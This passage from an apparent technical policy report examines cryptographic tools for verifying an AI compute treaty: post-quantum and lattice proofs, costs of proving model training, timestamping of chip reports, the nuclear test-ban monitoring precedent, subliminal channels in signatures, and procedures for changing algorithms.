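The open range has since shrunk from both ends. Fenzi and Sanso (2025) found strong attacks on tables built from small number systems, and these attacks affect settings in practical use. *Reed–Solomon Mutual Correlated Agreement Beyond the Johnson Radius* (Jo, 2026) proves security slightly past the old limit. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) shows that tables evaluated at randomly chosen points reach the best possible range, but fast provers depend on regularly spaced points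 like those in the example. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys the remaining open problems, for which the Ethereum Foundation has offered a prize.

The parties to a treaty have no reason to rely on unproven security margins. A blockchain has to send every proof quickly to thousands of computers, but B could store a thousand proofs a day of 600 KiB each in about 220 GB a year. Systems with proven margins are also becoming available. Kadianakis set developers a target of 100 bits of proven security by the end of May 2026, with proofs of at most 600 KiB, and 128 bits by the end of the year, with proofs of at most 300 KiB. Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026), in *zkEVM Security Sprint*, moved the second deadline to early December. Sun (2026), in *Formally Verifying the OpenVM RISC-V Extension*, announced 100 bits of proven security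 for one production system in February.

### Programs that predict their own test

The Fiat-Shamir transform has a separate weakness. In a live conversation, A can't know where B will test its claim, but with the transform, the test point is a hash of things A has chosen. If the program being proved can compute that hash, a cheater can write a program that computes its own test point and returns a false answer that will pass there. Changing the hash function doesn't help, because the cheater can put the new one in the program. Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov demonstrated this attack in 2025 on a family of protocols in practical use.

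*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to systems that generate their equations from a program, including variants of the well-known designs Spartan and Aurora. It also proves that a simple change, computing the first challenge from the generated equations instead of the program, stops the extended attack. The attacks need a program that the cheater controls, so both parties should agree on the exact program before A commits to any data. A general fix is harder. *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir* (Guan and Yogev, 2025) gives a version that doesn't treat the hash function as random, but it assumes that learning with errors is hard, which would make a hash-based proof depend on lattices.

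B can avoid the Fiat-Shamir transform by sending its random numbers live. A then gets one attempt at cheating instead of as many as its computers can make, so even 80 bits of security would leave it one chance in 2⁸⁰ of succeeding. But an outsider who later reads the transcript can't rule out that A and B agreed on the numbers beforehand. B might also choose numbers designed to reveal A's secrets, and not every proof system protects against this. The parties could use live challenges for routine checks and file a Fiat-Shamir proof of the same claim for later disputes.

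### Requiring two proofs

Programming errors can cause a proof system to accept false proofs even when its mathematics is sound. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) describes a tool that runs the same program through many proof systems and looks for disagreements. Ethereum's developers plan to have validators check three independent proofs of each block, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs plan Layer 1 zkEVM rollout*.

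A treaty could require two valid proofs from unrelated systems, as with hybrid signatures. That makes forgery harder but weakens secrecy, because an attacker who can extract the private data from either proof doesn't need the other. Hybrid encryption doesn't have this drawback. The parties should pair only systems that both hide the data for as long as it stays sensitive.

Many hash-based systems shrink their output by making a Groth16 proof that a hash-based proof exists, and B receives only this short outer proof, or wrapper. Anyone who knows the secrets from the Groth16 setup can forge the wrapper without having an inner proof, so the inner proof doesn't protect B against them. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) disallowed wrappers with trusted setups in its requirements for proving blocks in real time. B should ask for the inner proof, but A has to check that it hides the data, since some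 systems rely on the wrapper for that.

### Proofs built on lattices

Lattice-based proofs are shorter than hash-based ones. In LaBRADOR, which Ward Beullens and Gregor Seiler published in 2023, A multiplies a list of small numbers by a public table and sends the result as a commitment. To open the commitment in two ways, A would have to find two different lists of small numbers that give the same result, which is a hard lattice problem. A then shows that the numbers satisfy the required equations and uses the same method again to shrink the proof. A proof for about a million constraints is around 58 KB.

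| Type of proof | Typical size | Quantum forgery | Secrecy of old proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | 192 bytes | easy once τ is known | perfect, with good random numbers |
| PLONK with KZG | under 1 KB | easy once τ is known | nearly perfect, if blinded |
| Hash-based | 300 to 600 KiB | no practical attack known | nearly perfect, if padded |
| Lattice-based | 50 to 60 KB | no practical attack known | usually depends on a lattice problem |

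The efficient versions use structured lattices, the kind that the quantum algorithm of November 2026 attacks. CIRG's estimate of the resources the attack needs covers only ML-KEM and ML-DSA. LaBRADOR uses a smaller ring degree (64) and a higher rank than those schemes, which probably makes it harder to attack, but each proof system would need its own estimate.

Improvements to the attack could expose A's data as well as allow forged proofs. LaBRADOR itself doesn't hide the data, and designers who add secrecy usually do so with small random errors, as in lattice encryption. If someone later solved that lattice problem, old proofs could reveal the data behind them, as recorded encrypted traffic can once its encryption is broken. Groth16 avoids this weakness. Unstructured lattices would be safer but would make the proofs much larger. For military secrets, hash-based proofs are the better choice,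 and their extra few hundred kilobytes hardly matter.

### What proofs about AI models cost

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest figures for language models. In its system, A commits to a finished model, B chooses test texts, and A proves how well the model predicts them. Because A commits first, it can't adjust the model to suit the tests. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The other two rows cover systems that prove training itself.

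| System | Claim | Parameters | Proving | Checking | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | one training step | 10.1 million | 882 s | 0.13 s | 1.63 MB |
| ZKAudit | one training step | 3.5 million | 328 s | 0.006 s | 9 kB |
| zkLLM | one pass through the model | 7 billion | 388 s | 2.36 s | 183 kB |
| zkLLMPoT | score on 512 tokens | 1.3 billion | 41–59 s | 0.4 s | 17 MiB |
| zkLLMPoT | score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 s | under 0.5 s | |

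Liang and colleagues added up benchmarks of the separate operations on artificial data, so a complete proof may take longer. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models, but A does this only once. Both language-model systems also depend on BLS12-381. Liang and colleagues' bound on a cheater's chance of success relies partly on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, so a large quantum computer would eliminate their 127 bits of security.

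Other published estimates of proving time are much higher. *DiFR* (2025) cites 18 days for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, assuming a separate proof for every token. But to check a finished text, A can run all its tokens through the model in one pass, so proving should take far less time.

Even by the best figures, proving a complete training run is impractical. A 13-billion-parameter model needs about 1.3 × 10¹³ operations to process 512 tokens, which takes an A100 chip about a tenth of a second at a typical 40% of its peak speed. Proving that computation takes 131 seconds, roughly 1,200 times as long. A training run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations would take 16,384 H100 chips about eight weeks. At the same ratio, those chips would need about 180 years to prove it.

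Quantum resistance is a smaller obstacle than the overhead of generating proofs. Hashing takes less computation than elliptic-curve arithmetic, so a hash-based version wouldn't necessarily be slower, though the extended tables would need more memory. Hash-based provers have also improved quickly. Kadianakis reports that the time to prove an Ethereum block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and the cost fell 45-fold. Two more improvements of that size would offset a 1,200-fold overhead, but blocks are much smaller than training runs, and the easiest improvements may already have been made.

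A could instead prove a random sample of its training steps. It would commit to the model's state after every step, and B would then choose which steps to check. If A broke the rules in 10% of a million steps, a sample of 44 would have a 99% chance of catching a violation, and proving those steps would cost about 5% as much as the training. If A broke the rules in only 1% of the steps, the same chance of detection would require 459 proofs, at about 55% of the training cost. Neither sample would reveal a second run on chips that A never declared.

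Smaller claims are practical to prove now. If A wanted to prove that yesterday's hourly operation counts from 100,000 chips add up to less than a limit, the proof would cover 2.4 million numbers and about 4.8 million hashes. In 2024 the company StarkWare reported that its prover could handle more than 500,000 Poseidon hashes a second on a four-core processor. At that rate, the hashes would take about ten seconds to prove. Proving SHA-384 hashes might be a hundred times slower, but A would still finish overnight. A post-quantum version of zkLLMPoT could prove a model's test scores. That would help if the treaty limits dangerous abilities, but it wouldn't show how much computation A used in training, and A could submit a weak model while hiding a better one.

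For claims about a whole run, the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose is more realistic, because its machines can repeat the computation at normal speed. Spot checks could also help there. The lightweight method in *Towards Verifiable AI* commits to a model's internal values in a hash tree and opens a small random part of them. It needs no elliptic curves, and B checks the 3.4 MB result in 12 milliseconds. But the method reveals some of the weights, so A would want only the shared machines to receive them.

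### Moving to the new proofs

As with the chips' old signatures, the parties should set a date after which B accepts no new pairing-based proof, and remove the old verification software everywhere, including the part that accepts Groth16 wrappers around newer proofs. The date should fall well before a break looks likely, because one party may have computed τ in secret.

Before that date, both parties should timestamp the proofs B has already accepted, together with the exact statements, setup and verification program. A timestamp can show that a proof predates a publicly known break, but not that it predates a secret one.

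The parties should then re-prove the claims that still matter. An archived report only needs a new signature, but a new proof requires the private data behind the claim. A needs the original inputs, the random padding from its commitments and the agreed program. For claims about particular training steps, it also needs the model's saved states. For a model with 400 billion parameters, one saved state with the optimiser's data takes about 5 TB, so a thousand take about 5 PB. A therefore has to know in advance which claims it may have to re-prove, and the treaty has to make exceptions to any rule that requires A to delete the data.

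Replacing a proof is easier if A's old commitments are hash-based, since the new proof can refer to them directly. If A used Pedersen or KZG commitments, it must link them to hash commitments before elliptic-curve cryptography is broken, by proving that both contain the same data. Otherwise A could later open the old commitment to different data and produce a sound proof about that data. The linking proof is slow because it requires elliptic-curve arithmetic inside a hash-based system. For a large model, it may be quicker to open both commitments inside the neutral data centre.

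Many old claims won't need a new proof, since a daily total from 2029, for example, may no longer matter in 2035. Claims that a third party may have to judge should come first, such as the size of the training run behind a model still in service. B should also request new proofs for a random selection of the other claims. If A forged the original proof using a secret break of the old proof system, it can't produce a valid new proof from the data it committed to, and its failure would give B a reason to investigate.

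## Keeping old signatures and records provable

Re-proving an old claim requires A's private data. Keeping an archived report useful is easier, because B only has to show that the report existed before anyone could have forged it.

### Why a broken signature stops being evidence

Suppose a chip in A's data centre signed a report in March 2028 with ECDSA P-384, and a quantum computer broke that scheme in 2035. In 2045, B accuses A of exceeding the cap and shows a neutral panel the report, which has a valid signature and an operation count four times the cap. A then produces a second report from the same chip, for the same hour and with the same random number, which also has a valid signature but shows a count below the cap.

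The panel cannot tell which report is genuine, because by then either party could have computed the chip's private key. Even without a rival report, A could disown the first one by pointing out that B had a motive to forge it. The chip was scrapped years ago, so nobody can examine it.

*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) describes how to keep a signature provable after its signature scheme fails. If someone timestamps the document and its signature together before the failure, the signature remains good evidence, because only the legitimate signer could have made it at that time.

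### From a report to a dated root

For a treaty, the procedure could run as follows.

1. At the end of each day, B hashes every report together with its signature, the chip's certificates and the current list of revoked keys. A judge in 2045 will need all of these to check the signature.

2. B combines the hashes in a tree. For 24 million reports, the tree has 25 levels and ends in a single 48-byte root.

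3. A and B each sign the root and the date with a hash-based key and exchange signatures. A third party keeps a copy.

4. B stores the tree, which takes about 2.3 GB a day. In a dispute over one report, B shows the report and the 25 neighbouring hashes on its path to the root, 1,200 bytes in all.

5. Before any algorithm in the timestamp becomes weak, the parties timestamp the old timestamp under a stronger one. They repeat this for as long as the report might matter.

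Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch's *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (2007) made this method an internet standard for data that may have to stay provable for 30 years or more. Deleting one report doesn't affect the proofs for the others, so the parties can still discard records on schedule.

The root shows only that a report was created no later than the timestamp. To show that the report was created no earlier than a certain date, the chip can include the previous day's root in it, since nobody could have known that value before then. B can tell from its own random number that the report is fresh, but the panel can't, because B could have chosen the number long in advance.

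### Making the date hard to fake

A timestamping service could help a client by signing a false date. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) addressed this by linking the timestamps, so that each one includes a hash of the one before. The service can't post-date a document without knowing requests it has yet to receive. It can't backdate one either, because other people already hold later timestamps that leave the document out. Haber and Stornetta remarked that these limits don't depend on signatures, so they would remain even if a quantum computer broke the signatures.

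The links protect the records only if more than one party keeps copies of the old roots. A chain of daily roots from 2028 to 2045 would have about 6,200 entries, so a party with the only copy could forge a report and recompute the whole chain around it on a laptop in well under a second. Since 1995, the company Surety has used Haber and Stornetta's ideas, and it has printed its current hash in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020). Bayer and colleagues pointed out that newspapers end up on library microfilm in many places, which makes tampering very difficult. A SHA-384 root is 96 hexadecimal characters, so 17 years of daily roots would fill about 125 printed pages, and each party could keep a copy in a vault.

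A public *append-only log* does the same job online. Whenever the log grows, its operator publishes a new root and a short proof that the new tree contains all of the old one. For a log with a year of reports from a million chips, the proof takes about 1.6 KB. Web browsers already rely on such logs, through Certificate Transparency, to expose certificates issued by mistake or by fraud. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) lists three attacks that such evidence has to resist: creating a new valid record, keeping two conflicting versions of the log, and attaching a genuine record to a different event. An operator with two versions could show one to A and the other to B, and A and B would find out only by comparing roots.

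If A and B hold the only copies and these disagree, the panel knows that one of them has altered its copy but not which. A third copy shows which one did, unless its holder is helping one side. A's signature on B's root also helps, because A then has to explain why it signed. But signing keys can leak. *ELSA* (2018), a design for long-term storage, notes that a signature scheme is secure only while its private key stays private, whereas a commitment has no secret key to leak. The parties should therefore keep both the signatures and the independent copies.

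### Renewing a signature and replacing a hash function

If the timestamp's signature scheme is about to fail, the archive hashes the old timestamp and has the hash stamped under a new scheme, without needing the reports themselves. Ten years of daily timestamps, each with one SLH-DSA signature, take up only about 110 MB.

A weakening hash function is more trouble. Suppose SHA-384 starts to look unsafe in 2040, and B only has the 2028 root stamped again with a newer function. By 2045, A can produce a second, innocent report that leads to the same root, and the new timestamp supports both reports equally. To prevent this, B has to hash the original report and its old timestamps with the new function in 2040 and put the combined result in a new tree, which will not contain the innocent report. Haber and Stornetta mistakenly proposed renewing only the timestamp in 1991, and corrected this with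 Bayer the following year. In the open-source library that Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* documents, hash renewal takes the original data, while timestamp renewal works from the existing timestamps.

Rehashing takes little computation. Ten years of hourly reports from a million chips, at 2,000 bytes each, come to 175 TB, which a machine that hashes a gigabyte a second would finish in about two days. Data that B doesn't hold, or that has been deleted, is a bigger problem. B can rehash the reports it holds, and even the sealed logs, since it can hash ciphertext without reading it. But if the logs are in A's vault, only A can rehash them, and it could substitute different ones. A would have to prove in zero knowledge that the old and new hashes cover the same data, or rehash the logs in the neutral data centre. A deleted log can't be rehashed, so its old hash is evidence only while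 the old hash function remains secure.

The parties can lower this risk by hashing everything with two functions from the first day, as Harack and colleagues advise. SHA-384 and SHA3-384 would be a sensible pair because their internal designs are unrelated.

Gondrom and colleagues also warn that timestamping encrypted data ties the archive to one encryption scheme. If A decrypts its logs and re-encrypts them with a better cipher, the new files no longer match the old timestamps. A can avoid this by encrypting the old ciphertext with the better cipher, which keeps the timestamped data intact inside the new layer.

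### How quickly hash functions have failed

Two widely used hash functions have failed so far, and both gave long public warnings.

| | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 1992 | 1995 |
| First serious weakness | 1996 | 2005 |
| First full collision | 2004 | 2017 |
| Practical forgery by academics | 2008, a web certificate | 2020, an email-encryption key |

Researchers published a collision for MD5 eight years after finding its first serious weakness, and for SHA-1 after 12 years. The 2007 standard gives "SHA1 valid until 2010" as an example of a date an archive might record. The first published SHA-1 collision came seven years after that date, so an archive that followed such dates would have switched to a new hash function in time.

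Even a collision does less damage to old records than to new ones. A cheat has to choose both inputs to produce one, but a report filed in 2028 is already fixed. Replacing it requires a second input with the same hash, which nobody can find in practice even for MD5. But if A could already find collisions in 2028, it could have filed a report designed to have the same hash as an innocent one, much as the makers of Flame prepared a harmless-looking certificate request to match their forged certificate. Rehashing in 2031 would force A to commit to one of the two reports, though A could still choose which.

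These warnings came from researchers who published their results. AI systems are now finding weaknesses, so the next interval between warning and collision could be much shorter. The parties should therefore begin rehashing at the first serious weakness instead of waiting for a collision.

### When to renew

Suppose the parties first gave the March 2028 report an elliptic-curve timestamp, then in 2031 stamped the report and its old timestamp again with a hash-based signature. The panel in 2045 starts with the 2031 timestamp, which is still secure and so proves that the report, the chip's signature and the old timestamp all existed in 2031. Nobody could forge elliptic-curve signatures until the break in 2035, so the 2028 timestamp and the chip's signature are both genuine.

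If the parties had waited until 2036, the new timestamp would be just as secure, but it would prove only that the file existed in 2036. By then, anyone could have computed the keys of both the chip and the timestamping service and forged the whole file, including its 2028 date.

| First hash-based timestamp | Scheme broken in 2035 | Scheme secretly broken in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2028, same day | proves the report | proves the report |
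| 2031 | proves the report | leaves a year in which to forge it |
| 2034 | proves the report | leaves four years |
| 2036 | proves nothing about 2028 | proves nothing about 2028 |

The panel may never learn which column applies. In the historical cases, the secret lead lasted up to 16 years. If a break becomes public in 2035, someone may have had it since 2033 or since 2019. The parties therefore can't calculate a last safe date for renewal, and can protect themselves only by shortening the time between a chip's signature and its first hash-based timestamp. The table below assumes that secret breaks occur on average once every 50 years, the illustrative rate used earlier.

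| Interval between timestamps | Average wait for a report | Chance that a new secret break comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 18 months | 3% |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1% |
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 0.08% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 0.003% |

A daily timestamp requires one hash-based signature a day from each party, so there is little reason to choose a longer interval. *ELSA* assumes a more relaxed schedule, with RSA signatures at first and hash-based XMSS by 2030. That would leave a treaty's first two years of records vulnerable to a secret break of RSA, for no real benefit. If each day's tree also includes the previous day's root, every new timestamp renews all the earlier ones. The parties then need a special renewal only when they replace a hash function.

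No timestamping interval can prevent forgery if a party could already forge signatures when the chip made its report. But with daily timestamps, if B wanted to frame A, it would have to put the false report into that evening's tree. A could compare B's list of hashes with its own copies of what its chips had sent, and object while the chip was still in its rack and the electricity readings were still available. If B could wait until 2045 to forge the report, A would no longer have that evidence.

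Long chains of renewals weaken the guarantee slightly. Buldas, Geihs and Buchmann (2017) analysed a hash-based scheme of this type and found that its proven security falls with the cube of time. Keeping a record for 25 years instead of one therefore reduces that security by a factor of about 16,000, or 14 bits. SHA-384 has more than enough margin for this loss.

### The nuclear test ban network

The best precedent for signing treaty data over decades is the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force. By the end of 2025 the network had 293 certified stations that monitor for explosions or sample the air for radioactive traces, and its archive covered about 30 years, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna.

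The designers of test ban monitoring had to make data from a station in one country believable to all the others. The 1996 Sandia National Laboratories paper *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key signatures. Authentication with a shared secret key would have been faster, but every state able to check the data could also have forged it.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the network authenticates its data. A security token at each station generates the key pair. The operator sends the public key to a certificate authority through a secure portal, and the data centres in Vienna and the member states fetch the certificate from a directory. The station signs each frame of data, and the Vienna centre excludes a frame from event detection if its signature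 fails. Revocation lists record the dates for which each certificate was valid, which matters when checking old data. Stations also check signatures on commands from Vienna. The equipment sits in a locked vault or cabinet with an intrusion switch, and analysts compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network.

The network has already had to replace its algorithms once. *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, by Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues, explains that CTBTO adopted DSA with SHA-1 in 1999 and later judged both SHA-1 and the 1,024-bit DSA keys inadequate. CTBTO staff proposed moving to ECDSA in stages. In 2018, 13 years after the first serious attack on SHA-1, they were still testing ECDSA in their own software at stations in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine. The tokens needed new firmware, and in 2017 the maker of the preferred model announced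 that it was ending production. The replacement token cost €56 instead of more than €1,000.

ECDSA is a classical scheme, so the network will have to migrate again. CTBTO does not appear to have published a plan for doing so. The agenda for its April 2026 course for station key operators (*Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*) covered creating keys and installing certificates but didn't mention post-quantum schemes. Mukhortova and Afonin, two researchers from a Moscow university, did note at CTBTO's 2025 science conference that only special signature schemes resist quantum attack (*Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*). Another migration could be slow, since CTBTO installs the latest version of its station software only on newly deployed computers.

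The test ban can probably tolerate this better than an AI treaty could. An explosion shakes instruments in many countries, and member states can keep their own copies of the data, so a seismogram forged decades later would conflict with hundreds of genuine ones. There may be no other record of a chip's operation count, and A won't let other countries hold copies of the report. They can hold its hash if the parties distribute it on the day the chip signs.

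## Writing algorithm changes and mutual distrust into the treaty

All members of the test ban network accept the same algorithms, but rivals in AI might not, because each could suspect that the other's standards contain a planted weakness like the one in Dual EC. The same distrust shaped the earliest work on signed treaty data.

### Readings that the host can check and the monitor can trust

Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories worked on seismometers that one country would install in another to detect nuclear tests. The monitoring country has to know that the host hasn't replaced the readings, and the host has to know that the instrument sends only those readings, since it could also be used to spy. In the version that Omura describes in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications*, a tamper-proof module signs each block of data and sends it to both countries.

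*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains why a shared secret key would be awkward here. Anyone who has the key can forge readings, so the host gets it only after the message has gone out and must trust the monitor until then. With a public-key scheme, the host can read every message before passing it on but can't forge one.

However, a signature can also carry a hidden message. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) dates this discovery to 1978 and traces it to a different plan, which would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 American silos without learning which silos held them. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the Soviets would have built the cryptographic module in each silo, although one reader doubts parts of the missile background. If a module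 could choose among several valid signatures for the same answer, its choice could send the Soviets hidden bits, and ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000.

The ElGamal signature, an ancestor of ECDSA, shows how this works. Suppose the module's private key is 3 and its report is the number 12. The module should pick a random number for each signature, but it picks 9, the hidden message. It publishes the remainder of 5⁹ after division by 23, which is 11, and a second number *y* for which

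12 = 3 × 11 + 9 × *y*

when both sides keep only remainders after division by 22. Here *y* is 5. The signature (11, 5) passes the usual check, and the host sees nothing odd. Anyone who knows the private key can put 11 and 5 into the equation and solve for 9.

In an AI treaty, B might supply the signing modules for A's data centre and could build them to hide A's data in their signatures. One ECDSA P-384 signature can hide 48 bytes, more than enough for the AES key that encrypts a month of A's logs. A million chips that each send one signed report an hour could leak 1.15 GB a day. At that rate, leaking a model with 400 billion two-byte parameters would take about two years.

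The parties can close the channel by leaving the chip nothing to choose when it signs. An LMS signature contains one value that the chip would normally choose, which it mixes into the report before hashing. If A and B supply that value together and the chip uses its one-time keys in order, nobody can find a second valid signature for the same report. The chip could still send a few bits by delaying a report or leaving one out, so reports need a fixed schedule.

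### National standards outside the United States

China is running its own competition for public-key schemes and hash functions. Slides from the organiser, ICCS, titled *Introduction to the next generation commercial cryptographic algorithms program*, give a submission period from October 9, 2025 to June 30, 2026, with only updates to existing entries allowed in the last two months. In *China likely to have standards for post-quantum crytography in 3 years*, Chen (2026) quotes an expert who expects national standards by about 2029.

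Chinese researchers have focused on unstructured lattices, with schemes such as S-Cloud+. In March 2026, Wang Xiaoyun of Tsinghua University told reporters that international standards based on algebraic lattices "have some degree of security degradation", according to StratNews Global. Hers seemed to be a minority view at the time, but the quantum algorithm of November 2026 made it more plausible.

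State bodies are also preparing to use the results. In August 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a consortium led by China Telecom launched PQMagic, an open-source project for domestic post-quantum algorithms (ChinaTechNews, *China Counterattacks Western Quantum Threats With New Open-Source Cryptography Engine*, 2026). On November 20, a national committee published draft cryptographic requirements for critical infrastructure (ChinaTechNews, *China Seeks Public Comment on National Cryptography Standard for Critical Infrastructure*, 2026).

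Russia's standards committee for cryptography, TC 26, has been working on post-quantum signatures. Russian designers have proposed Shipovnik, which is based on error-correcting codes, and Hypericum, which is based on hash functions. South Korea finished a competition in January 2025 by choosing two signature schemes and two key encapsulation schemes.

Suspicion of foreign standards has some basis on all sides. In 2019 the French cryptographer Léo Perrin found a hidden algebraic structure in a table that Russia's standard cipher and hash function share. The designers had reportedly said they generated the table at random, but a random table would almost never have this structure. Nobody has turned the structure into an attack.

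### One scheme from each party

A and B need not trust each other's standards if each contributes a signature scheme and a report counts only when both signatures are valid. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) describes a similar solution for seismic data. It chains two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it supplied. An undetectable forgery requires every party to take part, so an arbiter can also believe the data.

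For AI reports, the American scheme might be ML-DSA, and the Chinese scheme might be a winner of China's competition. Each scheme should also use its own country's hash function, because a collision in a shared hash function could undermine both signatures.

The design protects each party less than it seems to, because each has to assume that the other knows a secret weakness in the scheme it contributed. For B, the pair is therefore only as strong as B's own scheme. If there is a 5% chance that A has secretly broken B's scheme, A has the same chance of being able to forge reports. With two schemes that B trusted equally, the chance would fall to 0.25% if their failures were independent. Each party could therefore contribute two schemes from different branches of mathematics. If each party's pair of signatures were the size of one ML-DSA-87 and one LMS signature, a million chips would send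 307 GB of signatures a day, which is a manageable amount.

Even four signature schemes can fail together if one AI system attacks them all, and adding signatures doesn't help if the chip is compromised. If a single processor holds all the keys, an owner who opens it can take them all. With separate modules from A and B, A would have to break into B's hardware to get all the keys, but both modules would still sign a false operation count if A altered the data on its way to them. Johnston, Timmons and Warner (2007) concluded in *Protecting Nuclear Safeguards Monitoring Data from Tampering* that seals and standard encryption don't protect nuclear monitoring equipment well enough against electronic and physical attack.

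Requiring both signatures also gives each side a means of sabotage. B could make its module fail and then accuse A of sending invalid reports. The treaty should treat a missing B signature as an equipment fault until inspectors have examined the module.

### Constants that neither side chose

Some schemes need public constants, and whoever chooses them may know of a weakness in them. A and B can instead generate the constants together. Each picks a random number and sends the other a hash of it, and they reveal the numbers only after exchanging hashes. They then hash both numbers into a seed, and an agreed program computes the constants from it. The seed is random if at least one of the numbers was.

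The last party to reveal its number can work out the result before the others and refuse to continue if it dislikes that result. Each restart gives that party another chance at a seed it likes, so a refusal should be public and count against it. The parties must also fix the program before they pick the numbers. In 2014 Daniel Bernstein and colleagues showed that someone free to choose among many innocent-looking recipes for generating a supposedly random elliptic curve could pick one that produces a curve with a secret weakness. If one curve in a million is weak, about a million recipes are enough to find a weak one.

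ML-KEM has little need for jointly generated constants, because every key pair comes with a fresh random table. Joint generation is more useful for Pedersen commitments and for the constants inside new hash functions. It can't remove a weakness that doesn't depend on the constants.

### Codes that need no hard problem

A and B can also authenticate live reports without relying on any mathematical problem being hard. *The Practice of Authentication* (Simmons, 1986) describes a physical precedent from the US military. Sender and receiver hold matching sealed packets, each containing a short random string. The sender opens one, adds the string to a message and encrypts both. If the string has *r* random bits, a forger who can't break the encryption has a one in 2^*r* chance of success.

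A one-time authentication code needs no encryption either. Suppose a report consists of the numbers 4 and 2, and B's module and B's headquarters share two secret numbers, *p* = 3 and *k* = 6. The module adds a tag,

4 × 3 + 2 × 3² + 6 = 36,

which leaves 2 after division by 17. A can see the report and the tag, but every *p* from 0 to 16 fits them with exactly one *k*, so A learns nothing about *p*. To change the 4 to a 5, A would have to raise the tag by *p*, which it can only guess. More computing power wouldn't help.

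At full size, a 2,000-byte report has 125 blocks of 16 bytes, and a forgery succeeds with a probability of at most 125 in 2¹²⁸. The module can use the same *p* for a day but needs a new *k* for each report. Each chip therefore needs about 146 KB of keys per year. A million chips need about 146 GB, which inspectors can deliver by hand.

Once B has received the day's reports and both sides have signed the day's hash tree, B can reveal the day's keys. A then recomputes every tag. Since each report has only one correct tag, A can tell whether the module has hidden anything in a tag, though up to a day late.

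The drawback is that B can forge a tag as easily as its module can make one. The parties could give ten neutral states separate keys, adding 160 bytes of tags to each report, so that each state could check its own tag in a dispute. But those keys would all have to stay secret inside a chip in A's building. The codes are a good second layer for live checks on the most important sites, alongside signatures anyone can verify.

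### Changing an algorithm without a new treaty

If the treaty itself named ML-DSA, replacing the algorithm might require a vote in the US Senate. Two existing treaties keep technical details where the parties can change them more easily.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows administrative or technical changes to its annexes without ratification. The director-general has 60 days to evaluate a proposal, and the executive council then has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the council recommends adoption and no state objects within another 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days after notification. The whole process can take up to 420 days. If a state objects, the proposal goes to the full conference. In November 2019 the parties, including Russia and the United States, agreed to add the Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals. The change took effect in June 2020, 27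 months after the Salisbury poisoning that prompted it.

Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the parties can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. They try to reach consensus first, but a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of both the developed and the developing countries can bind every party, normally after six months. Adding a new chemical requires ratification. The parties review the limits at least every four years, with advice from expert panels.

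An AI treaty could copy the separate annex and the four-year review. Its main text would define what the cryptography must achieve, and the annex would list algorithms, key sizes and dates. A joint review body, with cryptographers from both sides and neutral states, would assess each scheme. It could also collect the reports that CIRG wants from AI laboratories.

Majority voting can't work between two rivals, and under a unanimity rule, a party that had secretly broken a scheme could veto its removal. For signatures, the parties could agree that either may add a scheme but both must agree to remove one. A dishonest B could then add a weak scheme, but reports would still need valid signatures from all the other schemes. The annex should cap the number and size of additions, or B could overload A's chips. The rule doesn't suit private proofs, because each added scheme weakens secrecy.

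Each scheme should also have a replacement date, perhaps ten years after it enters service. A new scheme can take five and a half to eight years to reach most chips, so work on the replacement has to start almost as soon as the current scheme enters service. Every new chip should leave the factory with a standby scheme installed.

### An emergency timetable

In his 1985 paper, Simmons used two signature schemes to show how much a hidden channel could carry. J. M. Pollard broke one of them within a week of the conference. The treaty's parties can't wait 420 days to change algorithms after such a break. With 100,000 chips, A could complete a run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in about nine days, so it could complete about 45 such runs before the change took effect.

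The timetable below is one possibility. It assumes that most chips have a standby signature key.

| Time after the alarm | Action |
|---|---|
| At once | Either party names the suspect scheme, without having to give evidence |
| 6 hours | Both exchange archive roots and key registries and timestamp them with hash-based signatures |
| 24 hours | Chips add the standby signature, and verifiers reject reports without it |
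| 3 days | Inspectors at the largest sites read electricity meters and check enclosures and network links |
| 14 days | Inspectors have visited every declared site with more than 5,000 chips |
| 30 days | The review body reports, and the parties choose which older claims to recheck |
| 120 days | A hundred inspectors have re-enrolled up to a million chips that had no standby key |
| 180 days | The parties amend the annex, or the emergency rules lapse |

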